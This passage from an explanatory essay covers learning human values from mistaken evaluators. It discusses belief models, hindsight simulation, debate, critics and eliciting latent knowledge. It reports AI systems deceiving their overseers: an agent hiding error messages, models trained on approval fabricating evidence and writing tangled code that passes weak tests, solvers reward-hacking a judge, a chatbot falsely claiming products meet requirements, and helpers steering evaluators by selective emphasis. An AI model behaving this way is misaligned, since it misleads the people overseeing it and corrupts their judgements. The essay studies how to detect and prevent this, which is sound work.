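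A low estimate is therefore a reason to bring in a different kind of team rather than stop. The designer could recruit people from other occupations, countries or age groups and ask them specifically about the worlds that currently rank highest. A practical rule would be to stop once several very different teams in a row have found no missed feature large enough to outweigh the top world's lead.

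## Correcting the inference for what people could not see

Suppose a designer discovers, after evaluators have answered thousands of questions, that they never noticed who runs World A. Throwing those answers away would waste good evidence about comfort and health. The designer can instead keep them and have the learner treat a choice of A as a judgment about the world the evaluator believed A to be.

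In OpenAI's robot-hand experiment, for example, people approved of a hand that only seemed to grasp an object. A learner that accounts for their mistaken belief can treat their approval as evidence that they like grasping, not that they like a hand hovering in front of a camera. This requires a *belief model*, an account of what evaluators believe when they see each description.

### From descriptions to beliefs

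*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyzes AI systems that learn from people's comparisons. In its model, the evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file, and assigns a probability to each history that could have produced them. The evaluator compares the two options by their average value under these probabilities, with the usual Bradley–Terry noise.

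Suppose a prosperous town has a council that either faces elections or appoints its own successors. The evaluator would value the town at 20 with elections and 8 without. The description doesn't mention the council, and the evaluator thinks there is a 75% chance of elections. They compare this town with a poorer one, which is worth 10 and whose description leaves out nothing important. The evaluator's beliefs form a *belief matrix*, B, with a row for each description and a column for each possible state:

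| Description | Prosperous, elections | Prosperous, no elections | Poorer town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperous town | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Poorer town | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each row by the values 20, 8 and 10 and summing gives the apparent values, 17 and 10. The prosperous town leads by 7 points, so it wins 80% of the comparisons.

An ordinary learner assumes that people saw the true states. Both kinds of prosperous town have the same description, so it scores both at 17. Lang and colleagues show that whenever a given state always produces the same observation, ordinary fitting gives every state its apparent value, plus a constant that is the same for all states. A system that chooses by these scores will not favor elections. If a self-appointing council is slightly easier to bring about, the system will choose a town worth 8 over one worth 10.

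Such a system can end up with a worse result than it could have achieved only if people's errors favour that result by at least the difference in value. Lang and colleagues prove that the system must then do at least one of two things. In *deceptive inflation*, it makes people overestimate its results more, so that it looks better. In *overjustification*, it gives up real value to stop people from underestimating its results. One of their examples is a software agent that learns to hide error messages, because evaluators who see no errors aren't suspicious enough. In another, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so the agent learns to produce a long log that nobody wants to read.

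Neither problem would arise if evaluators reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the system chooses. They would know how often its prosperous towns lack elections and would rate those towns lower accordingly. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, so they instead ask what a learner could do if it were given the evaluator's beliefs.

### What known beliefs leave open

In the town example, a learner that knows B no longer assumes that both kinds of prosperous town are worth 17. It knows only that they average 17 when elections get three quarters of the weight. (The poorer town's value stays fixed at 10 here, since comparisons show only differences.) Many pairs of values fit:

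| With elections | Without elections | Average under the evaluator's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 17 |
| 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 14 | 26 | 17 |

Each row subtracts 3 from the first value and adds 9 to the second. The evaluator's beliefs cancel this change, because

0.75 × (−3) + 0.25 × 9 = 0

The *kernel* of B is the set of all changes that B sends to zero. Lang and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect belief model, the learner can recover the value function only up to a constant and a change in the kernel. In their setting, the value of a history is the sum of scores for its moments, which rules out some of these changes. In one of their two software examples, it rules out all of them, so the comparisons determine the value of every history up to a constant.

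A second description can also remove the ambiguity, even if it never mentions elections. Suppose it adds that the same family has supplied the mayor for thirty years, and the evaluator's estimate of the chance of elections falls to 50%. Their apparent value for the town is then 14, so it beats the poorer town 69% of the time. The learner now has two equations, with x for the town with elections and y for the town without:

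0.75x + 0.25y = 17

0.5x + 0.5y = 14

The only solution is x = 20 and y = 8. The learner has inferred how much elections matter from the answers of people who never knew whether either town had them. This works only if the evaluator cares about the mayor's family solely as evidence about elections and averages over the possibilities. Someone who just pictures a typical town would give answers that B doesn't predict.

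Lang and colleagues tested the idea on their two software tasks, using a program in place of the human evaluator. In four settings, ordinary fitting never led to the best behaviour, while fitting with the correct belief matrix did in three. They attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the comparisons had not determined the value function. They also give an example in which some value functions that fit the answers lead to worse behaviour than ordinary fitting would. Knowing what evaluators believed is therefore not enough to make it safe for a system to act on an arbitrary value function that fits their answers.

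### Features instead of whole worlds

A belief matrix for real worlds would need a column for every possible world, and nobody holds a probability for each of those. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in terms of features instead. Every world has a list of true feature strengths, and every description leads the evaluator to believe in a list that may be different. The evaluator cares about each feature by a fixed amount, so

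true value = sum of (weight × true strength)

apparent value = sum of (weight × believed strength)

The learner uses the second equation to find the weights and then applies them in the first.

In the three-world example, suppose the weights for comfort, health and control are a, b and w. Evaluators who don't notice control act as if it were the same in every world. From their answers, A appears to lead B by 3 points, and B to lead C by 3.

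| Pair | Comfort difference | Health difference | Believed control difference | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

This gives 2a + b = 3 and a + 2b = 3, so a and b are both 1, which is correct. The weight on control, w, is always multiplied by zero, so it could be anything.

A learner might have accurate records of control but assume that evaluators saw it too. With enough worlds, it would find that control never affects people's choices and wrongly infer that w is zero. With the belief model, the learner instead remains uncertain about w, which is less informative than finding the right weight but much safer than inferring a false one.

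Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the evaluator's feedback determines the value of every possible world. A model is complete whenever every world's true feature list is a weighted sum of the feature lists that evaluators believed when given some description. So evaluators can misjudge some worlds, but their beliefs must vary in enough different ways.

In one of their examples, an evaluator scores four pieces of code, one of which contains a security flaw that the evaluator misses. Since the evaluator never believes that a flaw is present, a value function that rewards flaws fits the scores as well as the true one. Adding a fifth piece of code, with a flaw that the evaluator notices, is enough to tell the two functions apart. The evaluator can still miss the first flaw, as long as the learner knows they missed it.

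Prior knowledge can serve the same purpose. In another example, a child scores stories on four features, including scariness and moral lessons. A learner can work out all four weights from the child's scores for four suitable stories. If the learner already knows that the weights on scariness and moral lessons are exact opposites, three stories are enough, even if none of them is scary. For whole worlds, though, such knowledge would be an assumption about what people value, and a wrong assumption would distort the result in the cases where no evidence contradicted it.

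Lang and Forré mostly assume that evaluators can score each option numerically. Comparisons show only the differences between scores, so the differences between beliefs must vary enough, as they do for comfort and health in the table.

### Getting a belief model in practice

A designer could start by asking some evaluators, after they compare two towns, how likely they thought it was that each one held elections. The question draws attention to elections, so these people shouldn't then make more comparisons of the same kind. Their reports would also be least reliable for features they had no concept of.

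Lang and Forré want to avoid listing people's features. They prove that the learner can use a different belief model if that model *covers* the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the true model allows. If the covering model is also complete, it gives the right values. But a covering model leaves at least as much undetermined as the true one, so covering more possibilities can make completeness harder.

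They suggest building a covering model from a *foundation model*, a large AI model trained on very broad data. Such a model turns its input into a long list of internal numbers, and research suggests that many human concepts correspond to simple weighted sums of these numbers. Their plan has two steps:

1. Give the foundation model what the evaluator saw, in a way that reproduces the evaluator's understanding, and find weights on the internal numbers that predict the evaluator's feedback.
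2. Give the model the full information and apply the same weights.

The difficult part is reproducing the evaluator's understanding. Lang and Forré suggest three ways to do this. If people only lack information, the designer can give the model the same incomplete description they saw. If people also misunderstand what they see, the designer could tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a version of the model from partway through training in the hope that it has similar blind spots.

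The second idea may fail because a model can change its answer without changing its internal numbers. Researchers can sometimes tell from those numbers that a statement is false even when the model outputs that it is true. But Lang and Forré cite a model trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments, whose internal numbers also helped predict those people's brain activity. The third idea assumes that an AI system develops abilities in roughly the order of their difficulty for humans, which is doubtful. An early model might know every country's constitution and still be bad at judging whether a room is comfortable.

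The first idea is the most practical. It changes ordinary training only by limiting what the learner sees during fitting to what the evaluator saw. This is because a learner that sees the full records can attribute people's approval to facts they didn't know. But if no description ever leads evaluators to think about control, their feedback can't determine how much weight it should get, and many fitting methods would leave that weight near zero. The system could then act as if control didn't matter, just as an ordinary learner would. Lang and Forré call the whole proposal preliminary and report no experiments.

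### Beliefs about what happens next

An evaluator may see everything in a history and still be wrong about what will follow it. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this problem from that of hidden information, which Lang and colleagues study.

Suppose two histories cover the next thirty years. In the first, people live well but exhaust the farmland. In the second, they live more modestly and restore it. Two evaluators both give the thirty years 18 points in the first history and 15 in the second. But one expects the exhausted land to cause hunger afterward, and the other expects factories to make all the food by then.

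| | First history | Second history | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who expects hunger | 18 + 4 = 22 | 15 + 10 = 25 | Second |
| Evaluator who expects factory food | 18 + 9 = 27 | 15 + 10 = 25 | First |

A learner that ignored the second number in each sum would think that these people wanted different things. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a model that includes it:

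score of a history = value of what happens in it + value expected after it ends

This score is called the *bootstrapped return*. The learner fits both parts to people's choices, then keeps the first as their goals and discards the second as their beliefs. It can tell the two apart because the second part, the expected future, depends only on how a history ends, while the first depends on what happens along the way.

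To test this, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so thought every corner was close to the goal. Although the two made different choices between short paths, the learner recovered the same goal from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to get the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both paths ended in the same place, because what the person expected to happen afterwards then cancelled out.

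Designers can use that last result directly. If both thirty-year histories ended with the same farmland, each evaluator would add the same number to both histories, and both evaluators would choose the first history. Comparing histories with the same ending removes a class of mistaken predictions without anyone having to model them. But it can't show how much people care about the ending itself, so designers would still need other questions to measure that.

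Marklund and Van Roy also prove that, under certain assumptions, the method recovers the right goals whatever the person believes about the future. One assumption is that the person expects the effects of any history to fade eventually. This is reasonable for a robot moving around a grid, but someone comparing worlds may care most about changes that nobody can undo, such as extinction or a government that can never lose power, and the theorem doesn't cover people with that concern.

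The method can also fail if people score a history by how far each decision falls short of the best one available, rather than by adding up what happens. If they are wrong about which decisions were available, their mistake ends up in the inferred goals, and none of the three methods the paper compares can prevent this. The bootstrapped method does recover the right goals when people judge only what happens in the history and ignore the future, because it can set the expected future to zero.

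Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that none of this helps with features of the history that people miss. They suggest combining their model, which handles what people imagine will happen next, with that of Lang and colleagues, which handles what people could not see.

### When the belief model is wrong

Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in B lead to only small errors in the inferred values if the correct B leaves no ambiguity. How small the errors in B must be depends on how much the beliefs produced by different descriptions differ. In the town example, the evaluator put the chance of elections at 75% for the first description and 50% for the second. The table shows what happens if the learner gets the second number wrong.

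| Assumed chance of elections, second description | Inferred value with elections | Inferred value without |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 20 | 8 |
| 60% | 22 | 2 |
| 70% | 32 | −28 |
| 80% | 2 | 62 |

An error of 10 percentage points exaggerates the importance of elections but keeps the two kinds of town in the right order. An error of 30 points reverses the order, which is worse than making no correction, since an ordinary learner would have scored both kinds equally.

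Work on other models of human behaviour supports this. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small but badly placed error in the model of a person can make the inferred values wrong by any amount. It also identifies assumptions under which the error in the values grows only in proportion to the error in the model. This is a reason to keep improving belief models, though a designer would first have to check that those assumptions hold for comparisons of worlds.

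*Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners given a correct model of a simulated person's bias with learners that modelled the person as roughly rational. Using the wrong model reduced the learner's accuracy much more than changing the person's bias did. In one example, a person who can see only a few steps ahead walks towards a nearby reward. A learner that models the person as having also considered a distant reward infers that the distant one can't be much better.

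*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), which studies learners that are mistaken about a person's available options, found that some errors do much less harm than others, while the worst can push the learner towards the opposite of the person's values. For the three worlds, neither obvious error in the belief model is safe, so a cautious designer cannot simply choose one. If the learner wrongly assumes that everyone noticed control, it infers that control is worthless. If it wrongly assumes that nobody did, it infers that people dislike comfort, as the learner with no record of control did. When only some evaluators notice control, the learner needs to know roughly how many, which the designer could estimate by planting features.

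Collecting more answers doesn't correct a wrong belief model. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) derive a limit on the error in learned values. It has one term for having too few comparisons and another for using an inaccurate model of hidden states, and only the first shrinks as comparisons accumulate. In their setting, the learner is the one that can't see the true states, so the result applies to mistaken evaluators only by analogy. But the same problem arises in the town example, where a million more answers would confirm the apparent values of 17 and 14 without correcting the assumed 80%.

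Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that designers have to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks. This is a serious problem for comparisons of whole worlds, where the important belief may be one that nobody thought to include. Lang and Forré's foundation-model proposal is meant to avoid this, but it is untested, so the objection still applies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a theoretical study of inferring goals from behaviour, concludes that removing all ambiguity and modelling error is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

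Designers can also influence what evaluators believe, so that there is less to model. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) studies how people's beliefs about an AI agent's capabilities affect the behaviour they prefer it to attempt. It shows in theory and in simulations that wrong beliefs about capabilities can lead to worse behaviour. In its human study, giving people information beforehand changed their beliefs and preferences, but the researchers didn't test whether this improved a fully trained system. The instruction to assume that anything unmentioned is the same as today is also meant to set evaluators' beliefs. It makes B easier to write down, but only if evaluators follow it, so a designer should ask some of them what they assumed.

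### One more question about A and C

After correcting for what evaluators missed, the learner knows that comfort and health each have a weight of 1 but knows nothing about w, the weight on control. Suppose it considers every value of w from 0 to 3 equally likely. The three worlds are then worth:

- A: 16 + 2w
- B: 13 + 7w
- C: 10 + 8w

A beats B only if w is below 0.6, and beats C only if w is below 1. B beats C whenever w is below 3. That leaves three possible rankings:

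| Weight on control | Ranking | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 | A, B, C | 20% |
| 0.6 to 1 | B, A, C | 13% |
| 1 to 3 | B, C, A | 67% |

The designer can now show control and repeat one of the three comparisons. If the answer is free of error, the most informative comparison is the one whose result the learner is least sure of. B is certain to beat C, so comparing them would provide no information. A has a 20% chance of beating B, so comparing them would provide 0.72 bits. A has a 33% chance of beating C, so comparing them would provide 0.92 bits, the most of the three.

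If the evaluator chooses C over A, w must be above 1. B then also beats A, since that only requires w to be above 0.6. So one answer about A and C settles the whole ranking as B, C, A, and corrects the comparison between A and B without anyone repeating it. This works only because the learner kept the old answers, which provide the weights on comfort and health. Without those weights, the learner could infer little about B from a preference for C over A.

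No evaluator has confirmed that B ranks above C. That ranking follows from the assumption that w is at most 3. If w could be 5, the designer would have to ask evaluators about B and C too.

If the evaluator chooses A, w is below 1 and C comes last. But there is only a 60% chance that A is better than B. The original preference for A over B might have been right, even though the evaluator hadn't noticed control when they gave it. Asking the evaluator to compare A and B again with control shown would settle their order.

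A designer who needs only the best world should ask about A and B first. The winner is the best of the three, since C can't beat B. Asking about A and C is better for finding the full ranking, which matters if the top choice might turn out to be impossible.

Real answers contain errors, so one person's choice isn't enough. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a single choice of C raises the chance that w is above 1 only from 67% to 81%. If 23 of 30 people with the same values choose C, that 77% share corresponds to a 6-point lead over A. C's lead is 6w − 6, so the best estimate of w is 2. Allowing for chance, w is probably between about 1.3 and 2.7, a range in which B ranks first and A last. The estimate is reliable only if the evaluators take in what they read about control and the designer presents it fairly.

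The result still depends on whether the learner correctly models what people assumed before. Suppose people had instead imagined that control equaled comfort, so that A seemed 7 points better than B, and B 5 points better than C. A learner that models them as ignoring control would infer a weight of 3 for comfort and 1 for health. After the new question, it would infer a weight of 3 for control as well.

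These weights still rank the three worlds correctly. But a world E with comfort 10, health 2 and control 5 has a true value of 22, well below B's 27, yet the learner would score E at 47 and B at 46. Repeating the other two comparisons with control shown would hardly reveal the error. The learner would predict that 83% of people choose B over A, when the true figure is 80%, and telling those apart takes more than a thousand answers.

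A better check is to show people two worlds whose health and control are plainly stated and equal, but whose comfort differs by 5 points. The learner would predict that 95% of people choose the more comfortable world, but only 73% would. About twenty answers are usually enough to notice this gap.

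## Helping people judge more of each world

All these corrections try to infer what people value from a poor judgement. A designer can also try to improve the judgement itself. Suppose the records of World A run to a thousand pages, and a clause on page 612 lets the council appoint its own successors. An evaluator with an hour won't reach that clause, but an AI system could read all the records and help them find what matters.

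Nobody has tried helping people judge whole worlds. Experiments so far use questions with known answers, such as whether a program works, so that researchers can tell whether the help made people more accurate.

### Why judging gets harder

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a language model on human approval affects the people who evaluate it. Their models answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. For the questions, the training reward came from a model of people's judgements, either on the same task or from general votes on Chatbot Arena. For the programs, it came from passing two very simple tests, because people in a pilot study mostly ran a few simple tests of their own. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

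| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of the same task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training on human approval hardly made the models more accurate. They got better at making up convincing evidence and at writing tangled programs that passed the tests evaluators thought of. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so a lack of effort doesn't explain why they were misled. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the models misled people far less often. The time limits were tight, so evaluators might have done better with more time.

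A system trained on people's preferences between descriptions of worlds could learn to leave out page 612 in the same way, even if no one intended it to.

### A critic that lists flaws

The simplest helper is an AI critic that reads the records of both worlds and lists the most serious faults it finds in each, with page numbers. For World A it might list a council that appoints its own successors (page 612), and for World B, damp homes (page 88). The evaluator checks the critic's claims against those pages and then compares the worlds.

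Using a critic to find faults assumes that the critic can recognise what matters to the evaluator, and that checking a fault is much easier than finding it. The second assumption is sound when the critic points to a clause in a world's charter, which anyone can read, but much less so when it predicts that the world's council will turn cruel within forty years.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics on programming problems and visual puzzles. One AI system proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was correct. The judge's score was the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted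 fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable benefit beyond the first critique.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But their explanation suggests that, before using a critic with people, a designer can check whether it finds faults that evaluators miss and whether evaluators actually turn to the pages it cites.

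Critics also miss things that people would catch. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed people who ran the reviewing for a large AI conference, where each paper had both AI and human reviews. Of the people surveyed, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. According to Elasky and colleagues, earlier studies from 2022 and 2024 found that AI critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and programs, although the critics sometimes objected to problems that didn't exist. So a critic's list is a useful addition to the evaluator's own reading, but a short list doesn't mean a world has few faults.

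### Two systems arguing before a judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. For worlds A and B, it might go like this:

1. World A's advocate describes its warm homes and good hospitals.
2. World B's advocate, which scores only if the evaluator picks B, searches A's records for anything that would change the evaluator's mind. It finds page 612 and quotes it.
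3. A's advocate answers that the council has governed well for thirty years.
4. B's advocate replies that nobody could remove the council if it stopped governing well.
5. The evaluator chooses.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. It rests on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Using debate to compare worlds also requires an advocate that can find important omissions.

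*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the newest test with people. Its five experiments had 507 participants in total and covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which was equally likely to be right or wrong, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

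The 16-point gain is encouraging, but the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give. If debate had only made people drop their first answers and guess, they would still have gained about 9 points. Results were also mixed when AI models were the judges. One model's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while another's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

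Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared groups whose initial accuracy was more similar. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions with a single adviser.

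A third study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), found no benefit from debate. Participants checked facts in sentences written by an AI system, and the study tested nine kinds of AI help. In the debate version, people saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. They did no better than people without help, whether or not the sentence was accurate. This debate had only one turn, and people could already search the web.

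Older experiments suggest why the results differ. Debate tended to help when the debaters could quote from a text the judge hadn't seen, and to help less when the judge could see everything. An evaluator who can't read a thousand pages is closer to the first case, so there is good reason to expect debate to bring out facts like the one on page 612.

Debate is a weaker reason to trust the final choice. Once both sides agree that nobody can remove the council, there may be no lie left to refute, but the evaluator still has to decide how much that matters compared with warm homes. An advocate can also offer an argument with so many steps that its opponent can't find the faulty one, such as a 200-step economic model in which the council always stays kind.

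Debate can also train models to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker AI model judging its solutions. Without a critic, the solver learned to get wrong answers past the judge, and its accuracy fell during training. With a critic that was also trained to win, peak accuracy was slightly higher (74.7% against 72.6%) and lasted much longer. But in early runs the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time, whether the solution was right or not. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room for complicated objections. An advocate for World B may need more than 150 words to explain how a constitution fails.

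### Judging the parts separately

Another approach is to split a world into parts small enough to judge. In *recursive reward modelling*, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people first train AI assistants on narrow questions, such as whether A's hospitals are better than B's or who can remove each council. They then use the assistants' reports to judge something broader, such as how well each country is governed, and train further assistants on those judgements. After enough rounds, an evaluator can compare whole worlds from a few reports. One assistant finds the clause on page 612 because its only job is to find out how each council can lose power.

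*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) describes the assumption behind all such methods, that people can oversee a hard problem by supervising the solutions to smaller ones and combining them. This fails when a world's value depends on how its parts relate. Suppose the housing assistant correctly reports that every home in A is warm, and the law assistant correctly reports that anyone may criticise the council. But the council also allocates the homes, and its critics wait twenty years for one. An evaluator who reads both reports will think that A has good housing and free speech.

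A designer can add questions about connections, such as "Who can take this away, and for what reason?" But there are too many possible connections to ask about them all, so someone has to guess which ones matter. It also helps to have one person follow a single inhabitant through all the parts, from applying for a home to complaining about the council, because the events of one citizen's life are spread across several reports.

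Combining the reports can go wrong even when each one is right about its own uncertainty. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, make this argument about AI safety research, where many studies may share the same hidden assumption. Something similar could happen with World A. Suppose three assistants examine the courts, the press and the auditors, and each estimates a 10% chance that its institution would fail to stop an abusive council. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

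0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. But if the council appoints the judges, editors and auditors, they may all fail together, and the chance could be close to one in ten. The three reports would look the same in both cases. Bowkis and colleagues think that neither recursive reward modelling nor debate has a good solution to this yet.

### Showing what happens later

People can also judge a choice after seeing its consequences, which Kaiqu Liang and colleagues call *hindsight simulation* in *RLHS*. For Worlds A and B, a simulator would run each world forward fifty years and show the evaluator what happened before asking which is better. In year 20 of World A, the council might close a district's hospital after a protest, and residents would have no way to vote the council out. Seeing this would teach the evaluator why control matters, even if they hadn't read page 612.

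Liang and colleagues tested the idea with shopping advice. They gave a chatbot the features of three products, and a customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater learned whether the purchase met the requirement. During training, a larger language model played the customer and gave the ratings. Afterwards, 200 people tried the finished chatbots.

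| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally until they found out what they had bought. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't.

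The method doesn't need a perfect simulator, because the simulated outcome depends on the product and not on what the chatbot says about it, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. This protection is weaker for worlds. A system that searches for the world with the best simulated future will tend to find worlds whose futures the simulator overrates, such as one governed by unelected councils that the simulator wrongly assumes never become corrupt. If the same system builds the simulator, the system's mistakes will affect both the world it proposes and the consequences it shows.

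Hindsight also fails if the harm comes after the simulation stops or happens in only some futures. If the council becomes abusive in 30% of possible futures, an evaluator who watches one of them will miss it 70% of the time. Watching ten would cut this to about 3%, but would take ten times as long. Some losses may not show up in any of the futures, because people who have never heard of elections, for example, won't complain about not having them.

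### Getting the system to report what it knows

A system that plans a world may already represent the important fact internally, even if no one has asked about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* means getting the system to report such facts when people can't check them. A designer could first ask the system questions about towns whose institutions people know well, and train it to give the right answers. The designer could then ask it whether people in World A could remove their council.

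But two very different ways of answering fit the training equally well. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes them using terms that Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2021. A *direct translator* reports what the system itself represents, while a *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the evidence they can see.

| Question | Truth | What people would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
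|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people in a well-known town remove their council? | No | No | No | No |
| Can people in World A remove their council? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The translator and the simulator give different answers only when people are wrong, and in those cases nobody can supply the right answer to train on. So the method assumes that the system has the knowledge and that something in its training favours the translator.

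Researchers have had some success recovering secrets that they planted in language models. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most reliable way to get the fact out was to write the opening words of the model's answer and let the model continue. An earlier study by the same group, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), trained a model to hint at a secret word without stating it. The study recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal numbers.

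These results may not carry over to facts that no one planted. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal numbers. It had been nearly perfect at catching programs that another model had deliberately sabotaged, but it did little better than guessing on their own models, which had learned to mislead people as a side effect of ordinary training.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a way to train a model without right answers. During training, the model learns what evaluators of different quality would accept, from careless to very thorough. In use, it answers as if for an ideal evaluator. This depends on the model correctly extending the pattern beyond the best evaluator it has seen. For World A, it would have to get from examples of thorough evaluators asking who appoints the council to a question that no evaluator has asked.

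### How to tell whether help works

One way to test these methods is *sandwiching*, an idea from Ajeya Cotra that Samuel Bowman and colleagues developed in 2022. Non-experts answer questions with an AI system's help, and researchers compare their answers with those of experts. The experts don't take part until the end, so the non-experts have to manage as people would with a problem that has no experts. If non-experts score 60% alone and 72% with help, and experts score 90%, then the help has closed

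(72 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 40%

of the gap.

People can score higher with an AI system's help without judging better. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had experienced tutors and people with no tutoring experience judge whether tutors had praised students well. With an AI system's advice, people did better than on their own but worse than the AI system alone, so copying its answers would have scored highest. The non-tutors followed the advice more consistently, which raised their accuracy, while the experienced tutors often overruled it when it was right. A sandwiching test therefore has to report results separately for cases where the helper was wrong, since those show whether people can still think for themselves.

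Sandwiching relies on experts to check the judgments that non-experts reach with an AI's help, and no such experts exist for whole worlds. A doctor can judge World A's hospitals and a constitutional lawyer its charter, but nobody has spent a career comparing civilisations. More fundamentally, the goal is to learn how the evaluator would rank the worlds if they were informed, and an expert can't decide that for them. A lawyer can tell the evaluator what the clause on page 612 allows, but not how much they should mind it.

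The best substitute is probably to test the help on smaller things that people can come to know well. For example, evaluators could compare two unfamiliar schools after an hour with an AI helper, then spend two weeks in each and compare them again. Their later judgement would replace the expert's, and it would still be their own. Another test is to plant features in descriptions, so that the designer knows what the help should bring out. Help that fails on schools will surely fail on worlds too, but success on schools might not carry over, because the most important features of a world could be ones that no school has.

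### When the helper steers the evaluator

The most serious objection to all this is that a helper can decide the answer. It doesn't even have to lie. World A leads B by 2 points on comfort and 1 on health, and trails by 10 on control. If an evaluator has time to consider only two features, the helper's selection picks the winner:

| Features the helper mentions | Apparent winner |
|---|---|
| Comfort and health | A, by 3 |
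| Comfort and control | B, by 8 |
| Health and control | B, by 9 |

Misleading help can lead people away from the right answer. In 140 sessions of Rahman and colleagues' study, someone began with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of these people still had the right answer at the end. Advisers were more persuasive when they were right, convincing 75% of the people who had started out wrong, but that advantage is too small to rely on when choosing a world.

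Evaluators may be even easier to steer when the helper obviously knows more than they do. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people are then more likely to defer when they shouldn't. A shared helper could also make everyone's judgements more alike. In a study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviews had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With so few people, the closer agreement could easily be chance, but agreement among evaluators is poor evidence if they all read the same critique.

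Evaluators without a helper are influenced too, because somebody chose what went into the description. If that person left out page 612, they steered the evaluator towards World A. But a helper that argues and answers questions can be much more persuasive than a page of text, so it needs stronger safeguards.

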